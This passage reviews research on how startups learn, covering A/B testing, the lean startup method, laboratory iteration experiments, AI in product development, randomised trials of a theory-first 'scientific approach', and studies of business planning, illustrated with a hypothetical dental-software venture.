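| What the comparison allows for | Difference in logarithms | Extra page views with a testing tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
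| General changes from week to week | 2.80 | About 16 times as many |
| Also permanent differences between startups | 0.46 | 59% |
| Also the number of other web tools in use | 0.12 | 13% |
| Also each startup's own growth trend | 0.085 | 9% |

The draft treats the logarithms as percentages, so it gives the last three figures as 46, 11.8 and 8.5 per cent. The gain took about a year to appear. The published version reports 30 to 100 per cent and the draft about 10. The estimate depends heavily on how the researchers analysed the data, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

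Very high and very low web traffic both became more common after startups adopted a testing tool. The chance of getting more than 100,000 page views in a given week, which only about 5 per cent of startups did, rose by 1.4 percentage points, and the chance of getting none rose by 0.7 points. Koning and colleagues think that startups with good ideas used the tests to find and expand them, while those with poor ideas found out sooner and stopped.

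The two effects came mostly from startups of different ages. Among startups with data on founders' experience, the estimated effect on page views was slightly negative, but not distinguishable from zero, for two-year-old startups whose founders hadn't worked at a startup before. It was clearly positive from about five years. The two-year-olds were also about 5 percentage points more likely to have weeks with no page views after adopting a tool. A startup that already has customers can use tests to improve a page that people visit, while a very new one is more likely to learn that few people want the product.

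That could be valuable, since founders who give up a hopeless project can start something better. But the data don't show whether the startups that closed were right to do so. Some may have abandoned a good idea after a small, unlucky test. The researchers also identified each startup by its web address, so one that pivoted and moved to a new site could look like a failure.

Koning and colleagues found that startups were not already growing faster in the year before they adopted a testing tool. They also looked at startups that installed an online font library, which shouldn't affect growth much, and found no effect after allowing for the same factors. This makes it less likely that any new tool would appear to raise growth. But it can't rule out the effect of something else that happened when testing began. For example, a startup might hire an experienced product manager who installs the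 testing software, rewrites the website and buys better adverts in the same month, and the whole gain would look like an effect of the software.

The researchers also couldn't see whether startups ran any tests after installing a tool, how many they ran or whether they acted on the results. They measured page views rather than sales. The startups in the study all had websites, which are cheap to change, so the result may not apply to a venture that makes medical devices.

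The startups that might have gained most from testing seldom did it. According to Duke's summary, 13 per cent of small startups without outside funding used A/B testing, compared with 25 per cent of those with angel or venture capital investors. Hasan blames a shortage of people with statistical skills outside the main technology centres. Another possible explanation, given the sample sizes tests require, is that many of these startups have too few visitors to learn much from a test.

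### Teams that follow the lean startup method

Besides running A/B tests, startups can test ideas by talking to potential customers. In 2020 Michael Leatherbee and Riitta Katila published a study of 152 teams that did this in a US National Science Foundation programme teaching the lean startup method. Most were trying to turn research into businesses. Teams that wrote down hypotheses and tested them this way were more likely to settle on one business idea. Teams with members who had business degrees took up the method less readily, perhaps because their training had taught them to analyse first.

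The dental founders can't sell anything until they choose a product, so settling on an idea is progress. But a team can settle on a bad idea, and choosing an idea doesn't mean the venture has grown. The study offers more evidence about how the method works than about whether it helps ventures grow.

Ted Ladd (2016) studied how the number of tests affects results among 250 teams in a clean-technology accelerator. Teams that tested at least some hypotheses did almost three times as well in a pitch competition as those that tested none. Among the teams that tested, however, those that confirmed more hypotheses did not do better. Ladd suggested that constant feedback can wear down founders' confidence and lead them to change their idea too often.

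This result may be because the first tests can stop a venture from making a very expensive mistake, while later ones often settle smaller questions. But winning a pitch competition may not predict growth, since judges choose the winners, and in the Nigerian competition their scores had no correlation with later sales. More committed teams may also have been more likely both to run a test and to prepare a good pitch.

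### Iteration in the laboratory

Researchers can randomly assign ways of working more easily in a laboratory than in a startup. In *On Repeat*, Kagan, Jost and colleagues (2026) did this with 638 participants at a German university. Some participants iterated, which the paper defines as switching back and forth between two parts of a task, a common practice in agile software development. Others completed one part before starting the other.

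In the first experiment, participants had 12 minutes to build crosswords from letter tiles on two boards, one for nouns and one for verbs. Some had to spend six minutes on each board, and others could switch between them. Everyone's pay depended on the lower of their two scores, just as an app can fail because one essential feature is bad. Participants who could switch scored 14 to 28 per cent higher, after allowing for differences such as age and education.

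In a second experiment, participants received ready-made words and only had to fit them together. Those who could switch still scored about 19 per cent higher than those who could not. They also took words off the board more often, an average of 3.5 times compared with 2.3, which suggests that returning to a board after a break made them more willing to start again.

In the third experiment, participants ran an imaginary lemonade stand. They tried different prices, colours, locations and so on, and saw the profit after each attempt. In one version, the best price depended on other choices, such as the colour of the lemonade. Participants who could switch between product and market decisions did 15 to 18 per cent better, because they tried a wider range of combinations. In the other version, each choice had one best setting regardless of the rest, and switching made no clear difference because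 improving one thing at a time was enough.

Being able to switch between parts mainly helped weak performers. In the version with interdependent choices, 52 per cent of those who worked on one part at a time got stuck near the worst of three local peaks (solutions that no small change can improve), compared with 20 per cent of those who could switch. Similar shares of the two groups reached the best solution, at 20 and 24 per cent respectively.

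The advantage also depended on the measure of success, and it disappeared when the researchers used the sum of the two scores, or the higher one, instead of the lower. It was much weaker when participants who worked on one part at a time began with the easier part. It shrank during the task, as people who had finished the first part applied what they had learned to the second. In the lemonade experiment, participants who could switch and were still exploring widely late in the task made smaller gains than those who had begun to refine a good solution.

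Kagan and colleagues suggest that an early-stage startup may do just as well by perfecting one important feature before working on the next. The dental founders could first make online booking work very well, then add reminders and billing. If clinics will buy the software only when all three features work, the founders should move between them instead.

These experiments don't show whether startups should release products to customers more often. Participants worked alone for a few minutes and saw an exact score straight away. Founders get slow and noisy feedback, so small samples can mislead them and bad luck can make them abandon good options.

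### What AI changes in the cycle

AI can help founders build new versions faster, but it doesn't bring more visitors to the website, so each test takes just as long. Suppose the dental founders need a week to build each version and an AI tool cuts this to a day. With a 56-day test, the whole cycle falls from 63 days to 57. With a three-day test, it falls from 10 days to 4. AI therefore speeds up learning most for founders who test changes with large effects, because those tests are shorter.

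AI can also suggest what to test. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), an AI system proposed that website forms would get more sign-ups if they were centred and had a soft shadow. When a large consumer brand ran an A/B test, the new form got 15,100 sign-ups and the old one got 3,400. The dental founders could detect a gain that large in less than a day. But this is a single result from a company with a lot of traffic, and most changes to a form will have a much smaller effect.

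Wang and Wu (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations*, used data on about 1,800 Chinese startups from 2011 to 2020 to study whether startups gain more from AI if they also test. They measured each startup's use of AI and the lean startup method by counting mentions in its job adverts, social media posts and news coverage. They measured new products by software copyrights or trademarks.

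Software startups that used lean methods released more products after adopting AI, usually a year later. Those that didn't use lean methods gained little, and among makers of physical products, AI without lean methods may have reduced output. AI that looks for new opportunities was associated with more new products in startups that built prototypes, while AI that improves existing processes was associated with more updates in startups that ran controlled experiments such as A/B tests.

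The benefit of combining AI with lean methods may have been small. In one of Wang and Wu's estimates for software startups, which averaged 9 products a year, a typical increase in AI alone was associated with 2.7 fewer products a year, while the same increase in both AI and lean methods was associated with only 0.1 more. Their evidence on speed is stronger. In startups that used lean methods heavily, AI cut about 45 days from a 180-day development time.

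Startups weren't randomly assigned to use either method, so Wang and Wu looked for outside influences on their choices. For AI, they used government incentives, which differed between provinces and years. This helps, but a province that promotes AI may also help startups in other ways. The measures are indirect, since a startup can advertise for an AI engineer without using AI well. The data also end in 2020, before today's AI systems, which can write software from a short description.

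In a more recent randomised trial, reported in *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) studied 515 high-growth startups. Every startup received AI tools, credits to pay for them and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. The researchers then gave a randomly chosen group case studies of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship, with topics such as defining the ideal customer and lean startup validation.

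The startups that saw the case studies found 44 per cent more uses for AI, especially in product development and strategy. They completed 12 per cent more tasks, were 18 per cent more likely to gain paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue of the other group. They also wanted 39.5 per cent less outside investment, while their demand for staff did not change.

The researchers varied what startups knew about using AI, not how often they tested. The comparison group even had some lessons in testing ideas with customers. The extra tasks may have included more tests, but the trial can't show whether testing raised revenue. It does show that founders with the same tools can get quite different results depending on where they think of using them.

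Revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of startups, so the average depends heavily on a few firms, and a typical founder should not expect revenue to double. The figures come mostly from the startups' own weekly reports, according to *The Mapping Problem*, a blog post that quotes the paper and was partly drafted by AI. Founders who had just heard how much AI helped other firms may have been more inclined to report progress. The programme lasted ten weeks, too short to tell whether the extra customers stayed.

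## Whether to form a theory before testing

Founders who work out why their business should succeed before they test it tend to stop weak projects sooner. They may also earn more, but the evidence for this depends on a few firms with very high sales. Most of the trials come from one network of researchers, some of whom helped develop the method.

### The objection to testing without a theory

Suppose the dental founders show their booking page to clinics every week and fix whatever the clinics complain about. After six months they will probably have a better booking page. But clinics may lose far more money through missed appointments than through slow booking, and the founders could easily fail to learn this because they only ask about the page.

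In 2020 Felin, Gambardella and colleagues argued in *Lean startup and the business model* that the lean startup method gives founders too little guidance on where hypotheses should come from, that customer feedback can teach only so much, and that the experiments lead to small improvements. Coali, Gambardella and Novelli (2024), in *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes*, recount the critics' comparison of a founder to a person looking for lost keys. Without a theory, the person looks under the lamppost, where there is light. A theory is like a torch the person can point at places that are dark to everyone else.

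Bocken and Snihur defended the lean startup, replying that its purpose is to reduce uncertainty through repeated experiments, involve customers and partners, and help a team learn together, not to come up with ideas. They also argue that a new business model can emerge along the way. Blue River's move from mowers to weed control is a good example, though many other teams that talked to customers may have only slightly improved their original product.

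Both sides want founders to test hypotheses before spending heavily, and Ries already tells them to start with the riskiest assumptions. The two sides disagree about whether founders should first explain how those assumptions fit together. *A scientific method for startups* (2024), by Felin, Gambardella, Novelli and Zenger, responds to a 2023 article by Blank and Eckhardt and argues that startups' experiments need a theory to guide them.

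### What founders do in the scientific approach

The scientific approach has four steps. Founders state a theory of why the business should work, derive hypotheses from it, test them, and compare the results with the theory. The dental founders might start with this theory: patients book weeks ahead and forget, so clinics lose income, so clinics will pay for software that sends reminders. They can turn it into three hypotheses:

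- Patients miss at least one appointment in ten.
- Text reminders would halve that number.
- A clinic that saw this happen would pay 100 euros a month.

If the three hypotheses are independent and each has a 70 per cent chance of being true, the whole theory has only a 34 per cent chance, so founders who feel fairly sure of every step can still be wrong about the plan. But they can check the first hypothesis in a few days by asking twenty clinics for last month's records, and if it fails they don't need to build anything. They should set the one-in-ten limit in advance, or they may persuade themselves that one missed appointment in twenty is enough.

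One founder in a London trial of the method sold consumer electronics. The founder's theory was that shoppers don't understand technology and only want to solve a specific problem, so technical details put them off. The founder concluded that "we must not advertise products, but solutions". To test this, the founder advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices and kept advertising others as products. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better. Memory cards grew to a third of the business, with 5,000 sold a month.

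This was not a rigorous test, because if the founder put the most popular cards in the new adverts, those cards would have sold better anyway. But the theory made the result useful beyond memory cards. If technical details confuse shoppers, the same kind of advert should also work for cables and chargers, and it should work less well on professional photographers, who understand the details. Without the theory, the founder would have known which advert sold more cards, but not where else to try it.

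### Four trials with 759 firms

*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combines four randomised trials of this training, two in Milan, one in Turin and one in London. The Turin trial was meant to reach more technology founders, and the London trial also admitted more established small firms.

The researchers gave every founder a free business course and randomly chose who learned the scientific approach. Both groups had the same number of sessions and learned the same tools. One was the business model canvas, a chart with nine boxes for things such as customers, costs and sources of income. Founders in the comparison group filled it in and discussed it with each other. Those in the scientific group also had to explain why the entries would create value for customers and how they were connected, and then write testable hypotheses.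 Later, both groups learned to run interviews, surveys and A/B tests. The comparison group could use these however they liked, while the scientific group had to use them to test their own hypotheses.

Research assistants phoned the founders about every four weeks, for up to 16 months in Italy and nine in London. They asked whether the founders had stopped the project, what they had changed and how much they had earned. Each figure in the table is the gap between the scientific group and the comparison group. The number in brackets is the p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if the training made no difference.

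| Trial | Firms | Termination, percentage points | Number of pivots | Revenue, euros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Milan 2016 | 116 | +3.5 (0.65) | +0.26 (0.02) | +10,799 (0.13) |
| Milan 2017 | 250 | +9.6 (0.04) | +0.01 (0.86) | +1,517 (0.14) |
| Turin 2018 | 132 | +15.8 (0.08) | −0.47 (0.19) | +3,254 (0.03) |
| London 2019 | 261 | +9.7 (0.04) | −0.04 (0.59) | +12,228 (0.16) |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 (0.001) | −0.05 (0.49) | +6,999 (0.03) |

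About four in ten founders in the scientific group ended their projects, against about three in ten in the comparison group. At any given time, founders in the scientific group whose projects were still running were about 44 per cent more likely to stop than those in the comparison group. Camuffo and colleagues also estimate that the scientific group stopped about 2.7 weeks earlier on average. That estimate covers all 759 firms, two-thirds of which never stopped during the trial, so it reflects how many founders stopped as well as how soon.

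Both groups pivoted about the same number of times on average, but founders in the scientific group were 8.3 percentage points more likely to pivot exactly once and 3.7 points less likely to pivot more than twice. Only 6 per cent of all firms pivoted more than twice, so the training cut that share by nearly half. Some of this reduction may be because founders who stop sooner have less time to pivot a third time.

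Camuffo and three co-authors published the first Milan trial, of 116 firms, in 2020 as *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*. They reported that the trained startups performed better, were more likely to pivot and were no more likely to drop out. None of the three later trials found a clear effect on the number of pivots, and all three found more terminations. Camuffo and colleagues point out that very few firms in the first trial pivoted more than once, so it couldn't have revealed a drop in repeated pivots. Founders who took the 2020 result as a reason to pivot more often were relying on a finding that was not replicated in the later trials.

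### How much the revenue gain depends on a few firms

The estimated effect on revenue was positive in all four trials, but in three of them it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Many firms earned nothing during the trials, and one earned 1.49 million euros. That firm alone adds about 3,900 euros to its group's average revenue, more than half of the 7,000-euro gap between the groups. If it was in the scientific group, assigning it to the other group instead would have eliminated the gap.

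A rough calculation suggests that the p-value of 0.03 is too low. With a standard deviation of about 83,000 euros in revenue and about 380 firms in each group, the standard error of the gap is about 6,000 euros, so chance would produce a gap of 7,000 euros or more about a quarter of the time. Camuffo and colleagues get a smaller standard error because they calculate it from differences between classes (the groups each instructor taught). This method often understates the error when there are few classes, and Turin, the only trial with a clear revenue result, had ten. The findings on termination and single pivots remain clear when the error is calculated firm by firm.

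The training also changed founders' reasoning only a little. Research assistants scored each interview from 0 to 5 for how much the founder used theories, hypotheses and tests. The scientific group scored 0.3 points higher on average, while the standard deviation across all founders was 1.2. From this difference, Camuffo and colleagues estimate that one extra point would raise the chance of termination by 28 percentage points and revenue by about 20,000 euros, assuming the training affected results only through this score.

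That may not be true, because the instructors knew which group they were teaching. Each instructor taught both groups, so one group couldn't do better just because it had better teachers, and the researchers supervised the sessions. In the second Milan trial and in Turin, the researchers also tried not to reveal to the instructors which method they expected to do better, and succeeded in all but one case. Even so, an instructor may teach a new method with more energy than a familiar one, and founders who feel they are getting something special may work harder.

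### Why trained founders might stop more often

Camuffo and colleagues offer a two-part explanation. The first part, which they call *efficient search*, is that founders with a theory can rank their ideas in advance and try them from best to worst. They may pivot early, but they soon run out of ideas that seem worth trying. The second part, *methodic doubt*, is that founders who have written down why an idea should work can also see how it could fail, so they demand a higher chance of success before they commit.

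Suppose the dental founders would pursue any idea with at least a 15 per cent chance of success. They give the dental software a 20 per cent chance, so they launch it. After writing down their theory, they notice how many things have to go right and raise their minimum to 25 per cent, which rules out the dental software. They give their next idea, software for vets, an 18 per cent chance, so they stop altogether. If they had given it a 30 per cent chance, they would have pivoted to it.

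This account fits the results, but Camuffo and colleagues developed it after seeing them. Efficient search alone would reduce terminations and methodic doubt alone would increase them, so a mix of the two could explain almost any change in the termination rate. In the Utah trial by Yang and colleagues, owners who put more effort into their theories overestimated their revenue more, which is another reason to question whether writing a theory makes founders more doubtful.

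### The same founders five years later

Stopping a project is an improvement only if the project was a bad one. Coali and colleagues tried to find out whether founders had stopped bad projects by following up the 382 founders from the 2017 Milan trial and the Turin trial. During the trials, founders regularly estimated how valuable their project would be, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scientific group lowered its estimates within the first eight weeks, while the comparison group's stayed about the same until later. Founders in the scientific group who later stopped had also raised their estimates early on of the chance that they would stop, so they seem to have expected it.

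To check whether the scientific group had become too critical, the researchers asked two consultants from a large Italian incubator to score 330 of the founders' original pitches. The consultants didn't know which training each founder had received or which projects had survived. The projects that scientific founders dropped scored no higher than those that comparison founders dropped. About 1 to 2 per cent of the dropped projects in each group had raised outside money, so the scientific founders don't seem to have dropped more projects that investors liked.

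Neither check is very strong. The consultants scored projects that later raised money only slightly higher than the rest, so, like the Nigerian judges, they may not have been able to spot the best ones. A project that stops after three months also has little time to raise money, however good it is.

The later results are more informative. In 2023, research assistants reached 282 of the founders by phone. The researchers classified the other 100 projects using a 2022 online search.

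| Outcome | Scientific group | Comparison group | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminated by the end of the trial | 45.3% | 31.8% | 0.007 |
| Terminated by 2023 | 75.8% | 81.8% | 0.15 |
| Led to a new firm by 2023 | 18.9% | 12.5% | 0.08 |
| New projects started per founder | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.01 |

Early on, more of the trained founders had stopped, but by 2023 slightly more of the comparison founders had. The later difference could easily be due to chance, but the early gap had clearly gone. The training therefore seems to have led founders to stop sooner, and most of the comparison founders who kept going gave up in the end. If the dental founders are going to fail, failing after six months would cost them much less than failing after three years.

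The scientific founders also started more new projects, as would be expected if stopping early left them time and money for something else. But this figure covers only founders who answered the phone, who were 81 per cent of the scientific group and 67 per cent of the comparison group. If the founders who didn't answer differ between the groups, the comparison is biased by an unknown amount.

The follow-up gives little reason to think that the training produced larger firms. Thirty-six projects in the scientific group and 24 in the comparison group had become firms. Among those that reported revenue for 2022, the scientific group had a higher average (720,000 euros against 415,000) but a lower median (57,000 against 100,000), because a few very successful firms raised its average. Only 34 firms reported revenue, which is too few for either difference to mean much.

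### Theory with evidence against evidence alone

In the Italian and British trials, founders in the comparison group could use the tools however they liked, so these trials can't show whether the scientific group benefited from having a theory or simply from testing more carefully. Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues (2025) came closest to answering this in *Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?* They taught some founders of agricultural businesses in Tanzania to test their ideas, much as the lean startup method recommends, and others to form a theory first and then test it.

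Their teaching example shows the difference. An imaginary founder in Dar es Salaam notices that city households spend 20 to 30 per cent of their income on charcoal for cooking, and wants to sell them bottled gas. A founder who relies on evidence alone lists assumptions about customers and their problems, then interviews at least ten people. The interviews show that families want faster cooking and less cleaning, while single people want cheap, easy meals. The founder stops targeting single people, lends gas canisters to ten families and checks whether the gas saves them time.

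A founder who starts with a theory asks why households use charcoal. Perhaps they don't know that gas is cleaner, or can't afford it, or have nowhere to refill a canister. Each explanation calls for a different product and different customers, so the founder designs tests to tell them apart. The tests show that households could afford gas but can't pay for a full canister at once. The founder then lets customers pay for gas as they use it, which requires changing the price, the equipment and the deliveries.

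Agarwal and colleagues randomly assigned 76 projects to the evidence group and 75 to the theory group. Five instructors taught both groups in six half-day sessions between October and December 2021, and the researchers collected data until July 2022. The theory group learned to explain its ideas better, but the two groups were about equally good at stating hypotheses.

Eight founders in the evidence group and seven in the theory group terminated their projects. Both groups had learned to test, and forming a theory had no visible further effect on whether founders stopped. This is slight evidence against the idea that theories create doubt, although with so few terminations the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

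The theory group's revenue grew by about 1,550 dollars more than the evidence group's, and its profit by about 1,490 dollars more, in a country where the average annual income is around 1,100 dollars. On average, the evidence group spent more than it earned throughout the trial. But only the profit result is clear, because the theory group's revenue growth could plausibly have been anywhere from about 370 dollars less than the evidence group's to about 3,460 dollars more.

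The profit result also deserves some caution because profit was not among the main outcomes listed for the trial in the AEA RCT Registry's *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurship and Innovation* (2021). Those were revenue, staff numbers, dropping out and pivots. Looking at several outcomes makes it more likely that researchers will find a clear result by chance. The researchers had also planned for 225 founders in three groups, including one with no training. Too few people applied, so the trial can't reliably show whether either kind of training is better than none.

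Agarwal and colleagues excluded four projects whose sales were about 60 times the average of the others. Three of the four were in the theory group, so excluding them probably reduced that group's lead. But the exclusion shows again how much a comparison between two groups of about 75 firms can depend on a few firms.

A theory may help founders see which changes have to go together. In the gas example, a founder who starts selling gas in small amounts but keeps the old canisters and delivery rounds will probably lose money. In the trial, about three-quarters of founders in each group changed their business model, but theory founders were about 20 percentage points more likely to change both the core of the business, such as the customers or the product, and the way it operated, such as its prices or sales channels.

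The theory group may have earned higher profits for reasons other than better decisions. The evidence group kept collecting evidence for longer after the course, which may have cost money. The theory group practised explaining its business as a connected story, which may have made its members better at persuading customers and suppliers.

### How independent the trials are

Alfonso Gambardella of Bocconi University is an author of the first Milan trial, the combined study, the five-year follow-up, the Tanzanian trial and the 2020 critique of the lean startup. Arnaldo Camuffo, also of Bocconi, is an author of three of these. People who develop a method are often the first to test it, and this team reported that its early finding on pivots did not hold up. Random assignment also makes it hard for researchers to bias the results on purpose.

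But the same researchers designed the courses, trained the interviewers and chose which outcomes to emphasise. They may have taught the scientific approach better than other people would, so a founder who learns it from a book or an ordinary business course may gain less. The follow-up doesn't independently confirm the combined study, because its founders were already among the 759. A different team ran the Utah trial, which had mixed results, but its exercise was too different to confirm or contradict the Italian findings.

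### When a theory is worth the effort

Forming a theory takes time and concentration, and founders can become attached to it and ignore results that don't fit. According to Coali and colleagues, a British trial by Elena Novelli and Chiara Spina found that the benefit of training depends on how clearly a firm has already defined its strategy. Agarwal and colleagues cite the same trial when they warn that the demands of theorising may make the approach a poor fit for founders with little experience or money. The average results therefore probably combine firms that gained a lot with firms that gained little or lost.

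Coali and colleagues also suggest that founders should sometimes skip one of the steps. If a product is so new that nobody can give useful feedback on it, founders may have to rely on a theory alone. If there are too many possible futures to think through, collecting evidence without a theory may take less effort. The trials didn't test either suggestion.

The number of tests that founders can run probably matters too. Suppose there are 20 possible versions of the dental product, with different customers and main features, and only one would sell. The founders can run four tests, each of which shows clearly whether one version would sell. If they choose versions at random, they have a 20 per cent chance of finding the right one.

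Now suppose they have a theory that narrows the choice to five versions. Four tests will then find the winner 80 per cent of the time if the theory is right, and never if it is wrong. The theory therefore improves their chances if it is more than 25 per cent likely to be right, which is the chance that five versions picked at random would include the winner. If working out the theory takes the resources of one test, they can run only three, and the theory has to be more than a third likely to be right.

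| Tests they can afford | Chance of success without a theory | Chance with a free theory that is 50% likely to be right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 20% | 40% |
| 8 | 40% | 60% |
| 16 | 80% | 87% |

The founders in the last two rows test the theory's five versions first and then try others at random. A theory doubles the chance of success for founders who can run four tests but raises it only a little for those who can run 16. A large online shop that tests hundreds of changes a month often doesn't need one. The dental founders, whose tests are slow and expensive, stand to gain much more from forming a theory first.

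## What business plans and prediction add

A theory explains why a business should succeed. A business plan usually also covers the market, the money and staff required, and the growth the founders expect. Ventures with written plans tend to do somewhat better than those without, partly because better-prepared founders are more likely to write one. The sales forecast is probably not a plan's main benefit. In a large survey, founders who combined planning with flexibility rated their results highest. In one computer model, flexible founders did better than planners unless the planners' predictions were right more than 75 per cent of the time, but nobody has measured that figure in real firms.

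### How a plan helps when its forecast is wrong

A business plan can be useful even if its sales forecast is wrong, because it can also expose gaps in the founders' thinking, coordinate people's work and help to raise money.

Suppose the dental founders have 400,000 euros, spend 25,000 a month and charge each clinic 100 euros a month. They forecast five new clinics a month. A spreadsheet shows that their money will run out in month 21, when 105 clinics are paying, but they need 250 to cover their costs.

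The forecast of five clinics a month is almost certainly wrong, but the founders would run out of money even with six or seven new clinics a month. With eight, their cash would fall to about 22,000 euros before it began to recover. The plan therefore shows a real problem unless sales beat the forecast by more than half, and the founders can fix it before they spend anything. If they could charge 200 euros and still sign up five clinics a month, their cash would never fall below 100,000 euros.

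A plan can also show who has to do what first. Suppose the dental software has to connect to the clinics' patient records, and the records company takes four months to approve a connection. If the founders write a timeline in January, they will see that they must apply at once to launch in May. If they don't apply until April, they will launch in August and spend 75,000 euros during the three-month delay. Applying in January saves that money whether ten or fifty clinics sign up in May.

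Mintzberg warned in 1987 that a ship on a fixed course in unknown waters is likely to hit an iceberg. Defenders of planning reply that a ship needs a map to avoid one. *Are formal planners more likely to achieve new venture viability?* (Greene and Hopp, 2017) presents both arguments. Both have a point, because some dangers are predictable and others aren't. The founders can put the four-month approval in a plan, but they can't predict when a rival will give similar software away.

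Plans also have drawbacks. Writing one takes time that founders could spend with customers, and exact-looking figures can make them feel more in control than they are. Critics think plans make founders slower to change their minds.

The effect on founders' confidence is less clear, and greater confidence is only useful if their project deserves to continue. IESE's *The power of planning for entrepreneurs* (2015) summarises a study by Brian McCann and Govert Vroom, who found that planning builds founders' belief in themselves and helps them judge their chances more accurately. Cassar, however, found that people who prepared financial projections were more optimistic about sales. Both findings could be true if founders learn from planning how hard it is to start a firm but not how slowly customers arrive.

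### Plans that founders write for other people

In 2004 Benson Honig and Tomas Karlsson argued that plans do little for founders except make them look credible to outside funders. They found that founders and funders both expect a venture to have a written plan before it asks for money. If they are right, founders who don't need money are better off working on the business than writing a plan.

Even if Honig and Karlsson are right, plans can still help a venture grow. Suppose a bank lends the dental founders 200,000 euros only because they have a plan, and they never use it after that. The loan lets them hire two salespeople they couldn't otherwise afford, and a researcher will correctly find that the plan increased their staff. But a founder with enough savings would gain nothing from writing the same document.

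Karlsson and Honig (2009), in *Judging a business by its cover*, point out that people were successfully starting firms before business plans became popular in the 1970s. So a plan isn't necessary, but it could still raise a venture's chances.

### Average results across many studies

In the meta-analysis *Should entrepreneurs plan or just storm the castle?*, Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa (2010) combined the results of many earlier studies of small firms into an overall estimate and found that firms that planned performed better. New firms gained less from planning than established ones, and the benefit also depended on the surrounding culture. Both the written plan and the process of planning were linked to better results.

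New firms may gain less from planning because they have less information. An established dental supplier knows its prices, its best customers and how sales change through the year, while the dental founders have to guess. Brinckmann and colleagues concluded that small firms should plan while they learn, and update the plan as they go.

A second meta-analysis, published in 2013 by Mayer-Haug, Read and colleagues, deals more directly with growth. Small and medium-sized firms that planned more, or whose founders were better at planning, tended to have higher sales and grow faster. Stuart Read and Nicholas Dew, who co-wrote the study, are also leading researchers on effectuation, so they had no obvious reason to favour planning.

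Neither average shows whether planning causes the better results, because averaging many studies reduces noise but not bias. If capable founders write more plans in every country, each study overstates the benefit of planning, and so does the average. Reviews of planning in large companies, which have been running for longer, found a weak positive link at best.

### Allowing for the kind of founder who plans

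In 2003 Frédéric Delmar and Scott Shane reported on 223 ventures that a random sample of Swedish founders had started in the first nine months of 1998. Founders who planned were less likely to give up, and they developed their products and organised their firms faster. Delmar and Shane think a plan helps founders decide sooner, have money and people ready when they need them, and turn a vague goal into specific steps.

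Delmar and Shane sampled new ventures rather than survivors, so their results include the ones that failed. But the planners may still have had more experience or better ideas than the others.

It is also unclear whether giving up less often is a good result, since in the trials of the scientific approach, most of the untrained founders who kept going gave up later. If a written plan makes founders more attached to a weak idea, fewer will give up, but they will be no better off. Faster product development is better evidence that planning helps, because stubbornness is less likely to explain it.

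Honig and Samuelsson, in *Planning and the Entrepreneur*, studied 623 people starting ventures in Sweden over six years and recorded whether they wrote formal plans and whether they changed them. Neither writing a plan nor changing it improved the ventures' performance. This may be consistent with Delmar and Shane's result if a plan speeds up the first months, when there is a lot to organise, and matters less once the firm is running. The early benefit may also have come partly from differences between founders.

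In 2010 Andrew Burke, Stuart Fraser and Francis Greene tried to separate the effect of writing a plan from differences between founders who plan and those who don't. They estimated which founders were likely to write a plan, and then how much the plan itself contributed to results. They concluded that plans helped small firms hire more staff and that the kind of founder who plans did not explain the gain. This result is the most relevant of these to growth because the study measured employment and not just survival. But the reliability of this kind of method depends on how well the researchers account for why some founders plan.

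### Comparing planners with similar non-planners

Greene and Hopp gave the fullest account of who plans, using an American survey that screened 31,845 people to find 1,214 who were starting a firm but didn't yet have one running, and followed them up with yearly interviews until 2011. After dropping people who had been trying for more than ten years and those with missing answers, they had 1,088 founders, of whom 269 wrote a formal plan.

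The outcome was *viability*, meaning that monthly revenue exceeded monthly costs, including the managers' salaries, in at least six of twelve months. By the end, 22 per cent of the ventures had become viable, 38 per cent of the founders were still trying and 40 per cent had given up.

Some kinds of founder were much more likely to plan than others:

| Founder or venture | Change in the chance of writing a plan |
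| --- | --- |
| Seeking outside finance | Up 19 percentage points |
| Wants the firm to be as large as possible | Up 7 points |
| Two more years of education | Up 5 points |
| Product is new to more of its customers | Up 5 points a step on a three-step scale |
| More experience in the industry | No clear change |
| Has started a firm before | No clear change |

Founders who were more educated or sought finance were also more likely to reach viability, so a simple comparison of founders with and without plans would attribute the benefit of education to the plan.

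To avoid this, Greene and Hopp used *propensity score matching*. They estimated each founder's chance of writing a plan from facts such as education, experience, ambition, savings and team size, then compared each planner with non-planners who had about the same chance. If two founders both had a 30 per cent chance of writing a plan, and only one did, their results should differ mainly because of the plan. After this adjustment, the planners were still more likely to reach viability.

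Matching adjusts only for differences that the researchers measured. Suppose two dental founders have the same degree, savings and ambition, but one already has ten clinics waiting to sign. That founder has a good reason to apply for a loan and write the plan that the bank requires. The venture will probably do better, and in the matched comparison the plan will appear to be the cause. Greene and Hopp calculated how strong such a hidden difference would have to be to overturn their result, which is a useful check but doesn't remove the bias. Many people also dropped out, and only 375 of the original 1,214 answered in the last round.

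Of the 819 founders without a formal plan, 385 had an informal plan and 159 had an unwritten one, so two-thirds of the comparison group had some kind of plan. Another 224 thought a plan was irrelevant, and 51 thought it relevant but never made one. The study therefore mostly measures the benefit of a formal document over notes or a plan in the founder's head. The benefit of planning over not thinking ahead at all could be larger, but the study doesn't measure it.

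Honig and Karlsson's objection also still applies. Founders who wanted finance were the most likely to plan, and some may have reached viability because a plan helped them raise money. Matching can't separate this benefit from the benefit of better decisions. Viability also isn't the same as growth, since a consultant who works alone and covers a modest salary would count as a success.

None of these studies randomly assigned founders to plan or not to plan. Together, they suggest that writing a plan has a modest benefit, probably larger for founders who need outside money or have complicated work to coordinate. They give little reason to believe that the benefit comes from predicting sales.

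### Prediction against control

Sarasvathy distinguishes causal founders, who predict, from effectual founders, who start from the means they have and make use of surprises. Her distinction gives another way to ask whether prediction helps.

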